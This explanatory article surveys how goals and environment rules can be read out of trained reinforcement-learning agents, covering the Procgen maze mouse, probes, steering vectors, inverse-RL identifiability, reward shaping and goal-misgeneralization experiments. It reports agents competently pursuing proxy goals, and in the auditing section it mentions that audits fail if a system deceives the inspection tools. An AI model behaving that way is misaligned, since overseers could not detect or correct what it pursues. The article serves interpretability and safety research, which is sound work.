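# Reading randomized goals and environment rules out of trained reinforcement-learning agents

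## What is hidden in a trained agent, and who is trying to read it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want, and an algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. In most current work, the adjustable part is a neural network, a long list of numbers set by training rather than written by hand. The people who trained the agent know what they rewarded and what sort of environment they built. It is an open question how much of this someone else could work out from the numbers alone.

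Simulated environments make the question testable. The experimenters choose and record the goal and the physics, so they can mark any answer right or wrong. Each recorded choice, such as the location of the reward or the strength of gravity, is a setting.

### The mouse and the cheese

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of sixteen small video games for testing agents. In one of them, Maze, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained networks on altered versions of this game. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the internals of one of those networks.

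An agent's policy, π(a | o), gives the probability that the agent takes each action a when it receives observation o. A policy network is a neural network that computes those probabilities. The mouse observes a colour picture of the maze, 64 by 64 pixels, and can move up, right, down or left, or stay put. It receives a reward of +10 for reaching the cheese, which also ends the episode (one attempt at one maze). The transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the environment passes from state s to state s′ after action a. In Maze, the mouse moves in the chosen direction unless a wall blocks it. Cobbe and colleagues made the Procgen games deterministic, so each action in a given state leads to one next state with probability 1.

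Training sets the network's weights, about 3.5 million numbers. The mouse starts out wandering more or less at random, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization raises, in small steps, the probability of moves that led to more reward than expected. The maze networks trained for 200 million moves on 100,000 different mazes. A program built the mazes from random seeds, a method called procedural generation. It can produce so many different levels that memorizing a few routes doesn't help an agent much.

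That variety matters for reading a trained agent. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on few levels nearly always overfitted to them, and that some games took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap in performance between training levels and new ones. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels became competent at the early levels, but did badly once the order was random. Such an agent may have learned little except routes. It only starts to make sense to ask what goal or physics an agent has learned when the levels vary enough that routes are useless.

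The training goal (what earned reward during training) can differ from the pursued goal (what the trained agent competently heads for). Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still headed for the corner, a failure they call goal misgeneralization. They say that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the transition rule, and its goals to understanding the reward.

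### Instruments for looking inside

The weights stay the same after training, but the activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output, change from one picture to the next. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, activations are arranged in grids called channels. Each grid is laid out like the picture, so a high value near its top left generally concerns something near the top left of the maze. The layer that Mini and colleagues studied, about halfway through the network, has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations.

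A probe is a small model that learns to predict a fact about the environment from a network's activations. Researchers collect many examples of activations paired with the correct answer, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

Resampling tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The analyst runs the network on maze B, saves the activations of chosen channels, and then runs it on maze A with the saved values in place of the originals. If the mouse in maze A now behaves as though the cheese were where it was in maze B, the network uses those channels' information about the cheese's position to decide where to move. As a control, the analyst can use a maze B with its cheese in the same place as in maze A, which should leave the mouse's behaviour unchanged.

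A steering vector is the difference between a layer's activations on two inputs. Mini and colleagues made their "cheese vector", v, by running the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. In a later run, the analyst replaces the activations x at that layer with x + αv, where α is a number the analyst chooses. Setting α = −1 subtracts the cheese vector, which should make the mouse act as if it had seen less cheese.

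### Three places where a setting can live

Some settings never change during a training run. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of fifteen networks that differ in just one such setting. Network n, for n from 1 to 15, trained on mazes where the cheese was always within the top-right n by n squares. Suppose an analyst shows networks 1 and 15 the same maze with no cheese in it. The pictures are identical and neither network has a memory, so any difference in behavior beyond the luck of random choices must come from the weights, the only place a network can hold a goal that stays fixed for the whole run.

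Reading out n means determining its value from a trained network. An ordinary probe on one network's activations can't do this, because n is constant within that network and every training example would have the same label. Each network provides only one labelled example, so an analyst needs to train many agents to build a dataset.

In the standard game, by contrast, the cheese appears at a new random spot in each maze, where the agent can see it. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), which uses the same game, describes it as having no partial observability, meaning that the whole maze is in view at every step. The weights contain some procedure for reacting to cheese, but they cannot contain its location in a maze that did not exist during training. That location appears in the activations once the network receives the image of the maze.

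Here "reading out" means locating the cheese's square from the activations. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because the square is visible in the input and a good enough probe could find it in the raw pixels. It is more interesting to claim that the network uses the cheese's location to steer, which takes an intervention such as resampling to establish. Mini and colleagues first identified by eye eleven channels that track the cheese, then tested whether those channels affected the agent's behavior.

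Some rules change from one episode to the next and appear in no picture. Maze has no such rule, but we could easily add one by having the program secretly swap left and right in half of all episodes. The opening picture is the same either way, so a network that sees only the current picture cannot choose well between the two moves. An agent that can remember needs only to press left once in an open corridor and see which way the mouse goes. It must then keep the answer in its memory, since its weights no longer change. In a recurrent network, this memory is a set of activations h that the network carries from step to step and updates with each observation.

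The ideal content of that memory is a belief, meaning a probability for each possible value c of the hidden rule. If the agent can see the state, Bayes' rule says how each step should change it:

b′(c) ∝ b(c) · P(s′ | s, a, c)

With the swapped controls, one informative key press moves the belief from one half to zero or one. Hidden friction or gravity takes longer to infer, because neighbouring values predict nearly the same motion. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) used this framing for agents that face unknown tasks, and noted that computing the exact belief is intractable in most such problems. Whether ordinary recurrent agents learn something similar on their own is an empirical question. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) hypothesized that they do, while *Hidden States as Value Gradients*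 (2026) treats this as the accepted reading.

The best-known example is OpenAI's robot hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) trained a recurrent policy in simulations that varied the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and many other quantities, without giving the policy any of these values explicitly. It then trained probes on the policy's memory to predict whether a given quantity was above or below average in the current episode. At the first step, the probes did little better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose above 80% for some quantities but stayed between 50% and 60% for the cube's mass. Reading out a hidden rule therefore means decoding the current episode's value from the policy's memory, and the result depends on when in the episode the analyst probes it.

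Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, describe the same arrangement in general terms: a context stays fixed over a series of episodes, the environment resets between them, and the agent keeps its memory, so that all adaptation has to happen there. A robot controller by Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, makes the separation explicit. During use its weights stay frozen and only a "belief" vector changes, pushed by the error between what the controller predicted an action would do and what it did. (They trained it to imitate correct actions and did not use reward, so it is a cousin of the agents discussed here.)

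Information about one physical quantity can be in two of these places at once. Gravity in the robot-hand simulations ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared by the end of training. Its value in a particular episode can only be in the memory, but anything the network has learned about the range is in the weights.

### What the analyst already knows

Mini and colleagues worked as informed analysts. They knew the game and where the cheese had been during training, so they knew to look for channels that tracked the cheese. They could also move the cheese around in mazes of their own and see which channels responded to its position. OpenAI's probes relied on at least as much prior knowledge, because someone had to choose gravity as a quantity to probe for and then label every training example with whether gravity was above or below average.

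A blind analyst is one who does not know the setting that the test asks for. That leaves a lot of room, because the organisers of a test may still disclose any of the following:

- The weights, together with the layout of the network. This is the minimum for reading from internals, and even the layout gives hints. Convolutional layers suggest images, and a recurrent memory suggests that something important was not visible at a glance.

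- The interface, meaning the number, order and meaning of the inputs and outputs. All sixteen Procgen games share one format of picture and one set of 15 action codes (which in Maze come down to the five moves), so the bare format says nothing about which game an agent played. An input with the label "left knee angle" would say a great deal.

- Observations, such as a batch of recorded pictures without labels. With these the analyst can compute realistic activations. But pictures from the training run of the corner-seeking mouse would give the answer away, since the cheese is in the same corner in all of them.

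- A simulator. The analyst can then watch the agent act and make inputs to order, and it becomes hard to say how much came from the internals and how much from behaviour. A simulator with an adjustable gravity setting also reveals that gravity is something the experimenters might have varied.

- A list of candidate answers. This turns an open question into multiple choice. For the fifteen maze networks a blind guess would be right one time in fifteen, whereas an analyst without the list would first have to think of asking about the size of the cheese region at all.

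I would expect the last of these to do the most to flatter a result.

### Microscopes and audits

One reason for wanting to read a network this way is a proposal called microscope AI, in which people would train a model to predict some body of data, never let it act, and inspect it to find out what it had learned. The name goes back at least to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger published on 1 November 2019 under the name evhub (2019). Hubinger credited the idea and the term to Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger warned that the wording was his own interpretation, and Olah thanked him in the comments. Olah's example was Google Translate, which people would inspect for the knowledge of language that its translations draw on, instead of using it to translate.

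Olah had come close to this in a January 2015 essay, *Visualizing Representations*, which compares looking at a network's internals to looking through a telescope, where what one learns about the stars is the remarkable part. He wrote that understanding a model must imply understanding its data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) then gave the proposal two steps. Developers first train a predictive model while checking with transparency tools that it performs no optimization. They then use the same tools to learn what the model knows and let that guide human decisions.

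The maze mouse fails the first step because it was trained on reward, and Olah suggested not building such agents. Keeping it switched off after training does not turn it into a pure predictor. Hubinger also doubted that predicting and optimizing can be cleanly separated, since a model that can identify the best action in a given situation must do some optimizing to find it. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Agents in generated environments can still be used to test the proposal's second step, because the correct answers are known.

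Auditing is the more immediate use, and *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* ranks it first. Developers look inside a system before releasing it to see what it learned, and if they find a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard the system and start again. Hubinger added that this works as long as the system is not actively deceiving the tools. To measure progress, Olah's team played an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with an image classifier, for example so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and a colleague has to work out the change from the network alone, without looking at examples of its errors. This is an early design for a blind test, although the colleague knows that someone has tampered with the classifier.

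Auditing and microscopy differ in what the investigator already knows. Developers who audit the mouse built the maze and chose the reward, so they know the training goal and are unsure only of the goal the mouse pursues. People who use a network as a microscope want facts about its world that nobody knows yet, so they have no correct answers on which to train a probe.

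## What mathematics says a policy reveals about its reward and its world

An agent's behaviour alone does not determine its reward, because many rewards fit the same policy. This holds even if an analyst has the complete policy, with the right action for every situation and no sampling error. Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, often makes this generous assumption.

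### Five cells and four rewards

Shrink the maze to a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The mouse can step left or right. A left step in cell 1 leaves it where it is, and the episode ends when it enters cell 5. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, here 0.9. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a larger expected discounted total from any cell. "Always step right" is optimal under all of these rewards:

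- Cheese: +10 for entering cell 5 and nothing otherwise.
- Step cost: −1 for every step.
- Direction: +1 for every step right and −1 for every step left.
- Zero: no reward for anything, which makes every policy optimal, this one included.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of rewards that fit a given policy. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total reward that the policy collects from that state onwards. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when, in each state, no other action leads to next states with a higher average value. In the corridor, the cell to the right must be worth at least as much as the cell to the left. Infinitely many rewards satisfy this condition. Ng and Russell chose the one that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives, which is a sensible convention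 but not evidence of which reward the trainers used.

The cheese and direction rewards are the corridor's version of the corner-seeking mouse, whose two candidate goals agreed on every training maze.

### Shaping

Designers sometimes add extra rewards for progress to speed up training, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found additions that never change which policies are optimal. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

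F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that Φ is zero where an episode ends. If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Every route from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best route doesn't change.

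The new reward can look nothing like the old one. If we start from the cheese reward and set Φ to 20 in cell 2 and 0 everywhere else, entering cell 2 gives 0.9 × 20 = 18, more than the cheese, and leaving it gives −20. Someone who saw only these rewards would guess that cell 2 was the goal. A mouse that walks right from cell 1 still collects 18 − 0.9 × 20 + 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, the same total as before. From cell 2, walking right gives a total of −20 + 0.81 × 10 = −11.9, while shuttling between cells 1 and 2 forever gives −20. The gap is 8.1, as it was under the plain cheese reward, where the same two plans gave 8.1 and 0.

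We can turn the cheese reward into the step cost by multiplying it by 0.9 and setting Φ to 10 in cells 1 to 4. The reward for an ordinary step is then 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, and the reward for the last step is 9 + 0 − 10 = −1.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number may make the optimal policy suboptimal. The direction reward is an example. If the ends of the corridor are joined so that a left step from cell 1 leads to cell 5, a mouse in cell 1 steps left under the cheese reward or the step cost. Under the direction reward it still walks the long way round, for a total of 3.44 instead of −1. No layout would make an optimal mouse behave differently under the cheese reward than under the step cost.

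### More environments, and agents that hesitate

This suggests watching the same agent in several worlds. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), took this approach, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity that one fixed environment leaves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a version for agents that choose partly at random, taking better actions more often. Such an agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, whose weight is λ. Its policy satisfies

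λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a), the action-value, is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts well afterwards (with the bonus counted in). These agents reveal more than a perfect maximiser, because the odds between two actions show how much better one is than the other. What stays hidden is the overall level V(s) in each state. Cao and colleagues showed that an analyst can pick any function v for that level and find exactly one reward that fits:

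r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′. The corridor has four cells in which the mouse chooses between two actions, so the reward consists of eight numbers. The policy supplies four, one probability per cell, and four remain free.

Cao and colleagues show that analysts can recover the reward up to a constant if they also know how the agent acts under a second discount factor or a sufficiently different transition rule. This result assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the ambiguity from shaping remains however the layout changes, as it did with the step cost.

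Procedural generation gives the maze mouse many thousands of layouts. Under these results, the layouts help identify the reward only if the analyst assumes that the same reward rule applies in all of them. Without that assumption, the mazes are regions of one huge environment, and the reward could differ from maze to maze.

Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the analyst wants. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together rewards that a given kind of evidence cannot distinguish. The ambiguity is harmless in an application if every reward in the group leads to the same answer. For example, the cheese reward and its shaped version predict the same route for the mouse, so an analyst can use either to predict the route, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know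 which one the experimenters wrote down.

### Agents that may not maximise

All this assumes that the agent pursues its reward competently. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) and conclude that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to determine what an irrational agent wants.

For example, one mouse in the corridor likes cheese and picks the best step towards it. Another hates cheese just as much and always picks the worst step by its own standards. They behave identically in the corridor, in the ring and in every other layout. Preferring the simpler explanation hardly helps to choose between them, because swapping "best" for "worst" and flipping the sign of the reward barely lengthens the description. A third mouse wants nothing and always presses right, and its behaviour in the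 ring distinguishes it from the other two.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any method that infers a reward needs a model of how behaviour depends on reward, and that nobody can write down a fully accurate one for humans. A trained network is an easier case because its trainers used an algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. An analyst who knows this can reject the cheese-hating mouse as an account of how the network was trained. This argument is better evidence about the training goal than about the goal the network pursues, since the two can differ.

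### What action-values add

Some agents learn the action-values themselves and act by taking the action with the largest one. With these numbers, much of the ambiguity disappears. For an optimal agent they obey the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Rearranged, it gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, ·)]

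where E averages over the next states that the transition rule allows. Here are the corridor's action-values, first for the cheese reward and then for the version with a potential of 20 in cell 2.

| Cell | Right, cheese | Left, cheese | Right, shaped | Left, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 6.56 | −11.90 | −13.44 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 7.29 | 9.00 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 8.10 | 10.00 | 8.10 |

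For a step right from cell 1, the formula gives 7.29 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 0 under the cheese reward, which is correct. From the shaped values it gives 7.29 − 0.9 × (−11.9) = 18, the reward that shaping adds for entering cell 2. Shaping shifts both action values in a cell by the same amount, so the two policies are the same, but the value tables differ by the potential.

The formula needs the correct discount factor. An analyst who assumes 0.99 instead of 0.9 gets 9 − 0.99 × 10 = −0.9 for a step right from cell 3, and −0.81 and −0.73 for steps right from cells 2 and 1. The analyst would then report a small penalty for moving that isn't in the actual reward. If each action-value is off by at most ε, the recovered reward can be off by as much as (1 + γ)ε.

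Even perfect action-values leave one kind of ambiguity about the reward. If a step has several possible outcomes, Q depends only on the average reward over them. A step that succeeds with probability 0.7 has the same action-value whether the reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, or 7 either way. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, and note that anything computed from Q inherits the ambiguities of Q.

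### From values to the transition rule

The same equation also runs the other way. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, assumes a known reward and discount factor, and a transition rule under which each action has one certain result. Then the value of the next state is

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a)) / γ

and the analyst looks up which state has that value. For a left step from cell 3 this gives 7.29 / 0.9 = 8.1, the value of cell 2. For a left step from cell 1 it gives 6.56 / 0.9 = 7.29, the value of cell 1 itself. The analyst has found the wall at the end of the corridor without ever seeing it.

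The lookup works only if every state has a different value. Suppose the cheese lies in cell 3 and the episode ends there. Cells 2 and 4 are now both worth 10, and the analyst can't tell which one a step from cell 1 leads to. Ties like this should be common in a maze with one piece of cheese, where all cells equally far from it have the same value under optimal play. Adamczyk suggests keeping all the candidates and narrowing them down, for instance by assuming that one step can't move the agent far, or by comparing values the agent learned for other rewards in the same world.

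Small errors in the values do no harm. If any two states differ in value by more than δ, and the values are accurate to within ε, Adamczyk proves that every next state is identifiable when

ε < δ / (2/γ + 2)

In the original corridor, the closest two values are 7.29 and 8.1, so the method tolerates errors up to about 0.19. Adamczyk tested it on an open five-by-five grid with random rewards, and the method predicted every next state correctly when the values were sufficiently precise. Those values came from repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to a small table, and a neural network's estimates would be less precise.

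An analyst needs the transition rule to recover the reward, and the reward to recover the transition rule. Without either, the action-values can't determine them, because any transition rule fits once the reward is adjusted to match. For example, the action-values are consistent with a world where the buttons do nothing and the mouse never leaves its cell. The reward for pressing right in cell 3 would then have to be 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, the reward for pressing left would have to be 7.29 − 8.1 = −0.81, and the other cells' rewards would follow in the same way. The equation allows this explanation, though a preference for simple rewards would rule it out, since the true explanation needs only one nonzero reward.

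### Asking a general agent about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recover the transition rule from the policy alone, without action-values. They study an agent that takes a goal as an input and can pursue many goals. An analyst can work out the transition probabilities of the agent's environment from how its choices change with the goal.

The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent sees the state in full, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach cell 3 and step right there, then be in cell 2 at the next moment", or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The proof also assumes that the agent's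 policy involves no randomness and that, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is a failure rate relative to a perfect agent. The proof does not depend on how the agent was built or trained.

Now let the corridor be slippery, and let the mouse walk on freely after reaching cell 5. A right step from cell 3 throws the mouse back to cell 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise takes it to cell 4. To measure this probability, the analyst offers the mouse two plans and lets it satisfy either one:

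- Press right now. Then go to cell 3 and press right there, ten times in all, and slip at most k times.
- Press left now. Then make the same ten attempts, and slip more than k times.

The mouse can't influence how often it slips. It can only bet on the likelier outcome, and its first key press shows which outcome it bet on. The number of slips in ten attempts follows the binomial distribution.

| k | Chance of at most k slips | Chance of more than k slips | A perfect mouse presses |
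|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | left |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | left |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | right |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | right |

The analyst raises k until the mouse switches, here at k* = 3. This is the median number of slips, which is always close to the number of attempts, m, times the slip probability. The proof of the general bound uses k*/m as the estimate of that probability, which gives 0.3. The algorithm that Richens and colleagues print uses (k* − ½)/m, which gives 0.25. With a hundred attempts, the switch comes at 30 and the estimates are 0.3 and 0.295.

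A less reliable mouse makes the switch less informative. At δ = 0.5 it may settle for a bet with half the chance of the better one. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, and k*/m could come out anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Richens and colleagues' main theorem bounds the error for any depth n > 1 and any failure rate δ. With P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

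Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first key press takes one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. At that depth, with P = 0.3, the error bound is 0.145 for a perfect mouse (δ = 0) and 0.205 for a mouse with δ = 0.5. With a hundred attempts, at depth 201, the bound for a perfect mouse falls to 0.046. If the failure rate is small and the depth is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

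The bound is zero when P is 0 or 1, so a deterministic rule could be recovered exactly from an agent that met the conditions. The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.01 at depth 201, the permitted error is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself, and an imperfect agent may never have learned that the event can happen.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount. With questions at a depth setting of 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's bound worthless for them. The questioner saw only the agents' choices, but each agent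 built an explicit model of its world and planned with it, a design meant to produce coherent answers to such questions. An ordinary policy network might not answer them coherently.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve with its next step, its policy does not limit any single transition probability. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effect. Whatever the agent does there is optimal, so the slip probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

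### What the questioner has to know

Richens and colleagues call their algorithm unsupervised because its only input from the agent is the policy. The person running it must still know the possible states and actions, how to express a goal in the form the agent accepts, and that the agent is competent. That person can already label the rows and columns of the probability table, and only its entries are unknown. In the terms of the previous section, they are blind to the setting but have full knowledge of the interface.

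The theorem does not cover the maze mouse, for the simpler reason that the mouse is not given goals as input. Moving the cheese changes where the mouse goes, much as giving it a new destination would, but no picture of a maze can express "slip at most three times in ten". Richens and colleagues place their result beside two older problems. Planning works out a policy from a world and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and a world, and their own algorithm works out the world from a policy and its goals. Each starts with two of the three, whereas a blind analyst with a single-purpose agent has only the policy.

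Hidden rules are a further difficulty because the theorem covers only worlds the agent sees in full. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case, which would include secret gravity or swapped controls.

The theorem bears directly on what world an agent was trained in. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, the same questions recover that model, even if it is wrong. A mouse trained with a slip probability of 0.3 and moved to a dry corridor would keep betting as if the floor were wet, so the analyst would recover the training value.

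### What the internals can add

Running a network on every possible input would reveal its policy completely. The weights determine the policy, so they contain at least as much information, and the question is whether they contain more.

One practical advantage of inspecting the weights is that it can avoid a very large number of queries. The mouse's picture has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each. At 256 levels per value, that allows about 10 to the power 29,592 different pictures, far too many to test. Even Richens and colleagues' tiny worlds require many questions. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 possible transitions, each needing about seven questions at a hundred attempts, if the analyst finds the switch by repeated halving. If a network reacts strangely to one rare pattern, random queries could run for centuries without hitting it. The weights that respond to the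 pattern are available to inspect from the start, though people may not be able to find them. The theorem implies that a sufficiently capable agent's activations encode a model of its world, since the policy is computed from them, but it doesn't show where or in what form.

Looking inside an agent can also reveal knowledge that it fails to use. Richens and colleagues concede that an agent might learn its world well but plan badly, in which case their questions would underestimate its knowledge while a probe might detect it. But when a probe succeeds, it can be hard to tell whether the knowledge was in the agent or in the probe.

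Some networks have outputs that the agent doesn't use to act. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that trained the maze mouse, normally trains the policy alongside a value head, which estimates V(s), the discounted reward still to come. In the corridor, the head would output 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 in cells 1 to 4. Subtracting 0.9 times the next cell's value from each gives the rewards along the route, which are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The shaped reward and the step cost would each produce a different series. The values also show whether the rewards were positive or negative, because training fits the head to the rewards the agent received. A cheese-hater with the mouse's policy would therefore have negative values. For left steps, which the optimal mouse never takes, the head gives only an upper limit on the reward. The analyst also needs to know the discount factor and the transition rule,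 and that the head's estimates are accurate.

Training can also leave differences in a network that never appear in its actions. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners. One starts from ordinary action-values and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping, but its initial action-values have the potential Φ(s) added to them. Wiewiora proves that both make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable. Their stored values still differ by Φ(s) in every state. After full training in the corridor, one table would have −11.9 for a right step from cell 2 and the other 8.1, so an analyst who could read the tables could tell which mouse had received the shaped reward. If training stopped before the second mouse had visited cell 2, its table would still show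 the initial 20 there, which the analyst might mistake for a reward. Weights attached to inputs that the agent never used can keep similar traces, which can reveal the task it trained on.

None of this can recover a setting that never affected training. Suppose the experimenters set a reward of a million for jumping from cell 1 to cell 5 in one step. No mouse can make that jump, so the reward never affects a training update, and the trained network would be the same if the reward were zero.

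## Agents trained on different known goals, compared by behaviour

If the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze, rewarding the agent for getting the cheese produces the same updates as rewarding it for reaching that corner and, with the same random choices, the same network. The simplest way to find out which goal such an agent pursues is to run it in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

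### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained and tested agents on altered versions of three Procgen games. In each experiment, something else coincided with the reward during training, and the test levels separated the two.

| Game | What earned reward | What went with it in training | Change at test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | The right-hand end of the level, next to a wall | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
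| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Yellow colour and line shape always together | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, at one key each | Collecting keys, because there were twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

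The agents remained skilful. In CoinRun, for example, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles on its way past the coin. The 89% figure comes from 102 runs and excludes those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the last game, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

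In CoinRun, agents went for the coin far more reliably when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, which separated the goal of getting the coin from that of running right. Agents that had only seen coins at the end of levels still missed them somewhat less often than a policy that ignored coins would have, so "run right" describes their goal well but not perfectly.

In CoinRun, the value head was also a poor guide to what had earned reward. The agent had been rewarded for collecting coins, but in 950 images from the game's levels, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the value estimates, which were much higher at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got there.

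To tell a misdirected agent from an incompetent one, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the route it takes. One averages the probability of that route over a list of goals that a goal-seeker might have, and the other averages it over simple rules that react to whatever is in front of the agent. If reward is low and the first probability is higher, the agent is competently pursuing something else. Bayes' rule then says which goal R on the list is most likely:

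P(R | route) ∝ P(route | R) · P(R)

They tested this on scripted routes in a 20 by 20 grid. Routes that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeker, compared with 0.07 for routes that imitated an agent lost away from its memorized path. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

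### How many levels have to separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) followed up with three similar maze games and varied the share of training levels that separate the two goals. They also proved that a small share may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 per level and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that only gets within 0.01 of the best possible score can end with that agent.

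Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended one. This was true in two games, one with cheese in a corner and one with keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than it could. Once an agent ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so it sees more of them. In the corner game, all these methods worked at 1%. The most elaborate one, which also edited levels and calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. When the same method estimated the best score from experience, it did worse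 than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. Two agents with the same recorded reward and mixture of levels can therefore pursue different goals if their trainers chose levels from that mixture differently.

### Same training, different seeds

The random seed alone can also change the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to study the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. They first found that shrinking the picture to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels in the original experiment had made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. Some of the 89% therefore came from agents that could not see the line.

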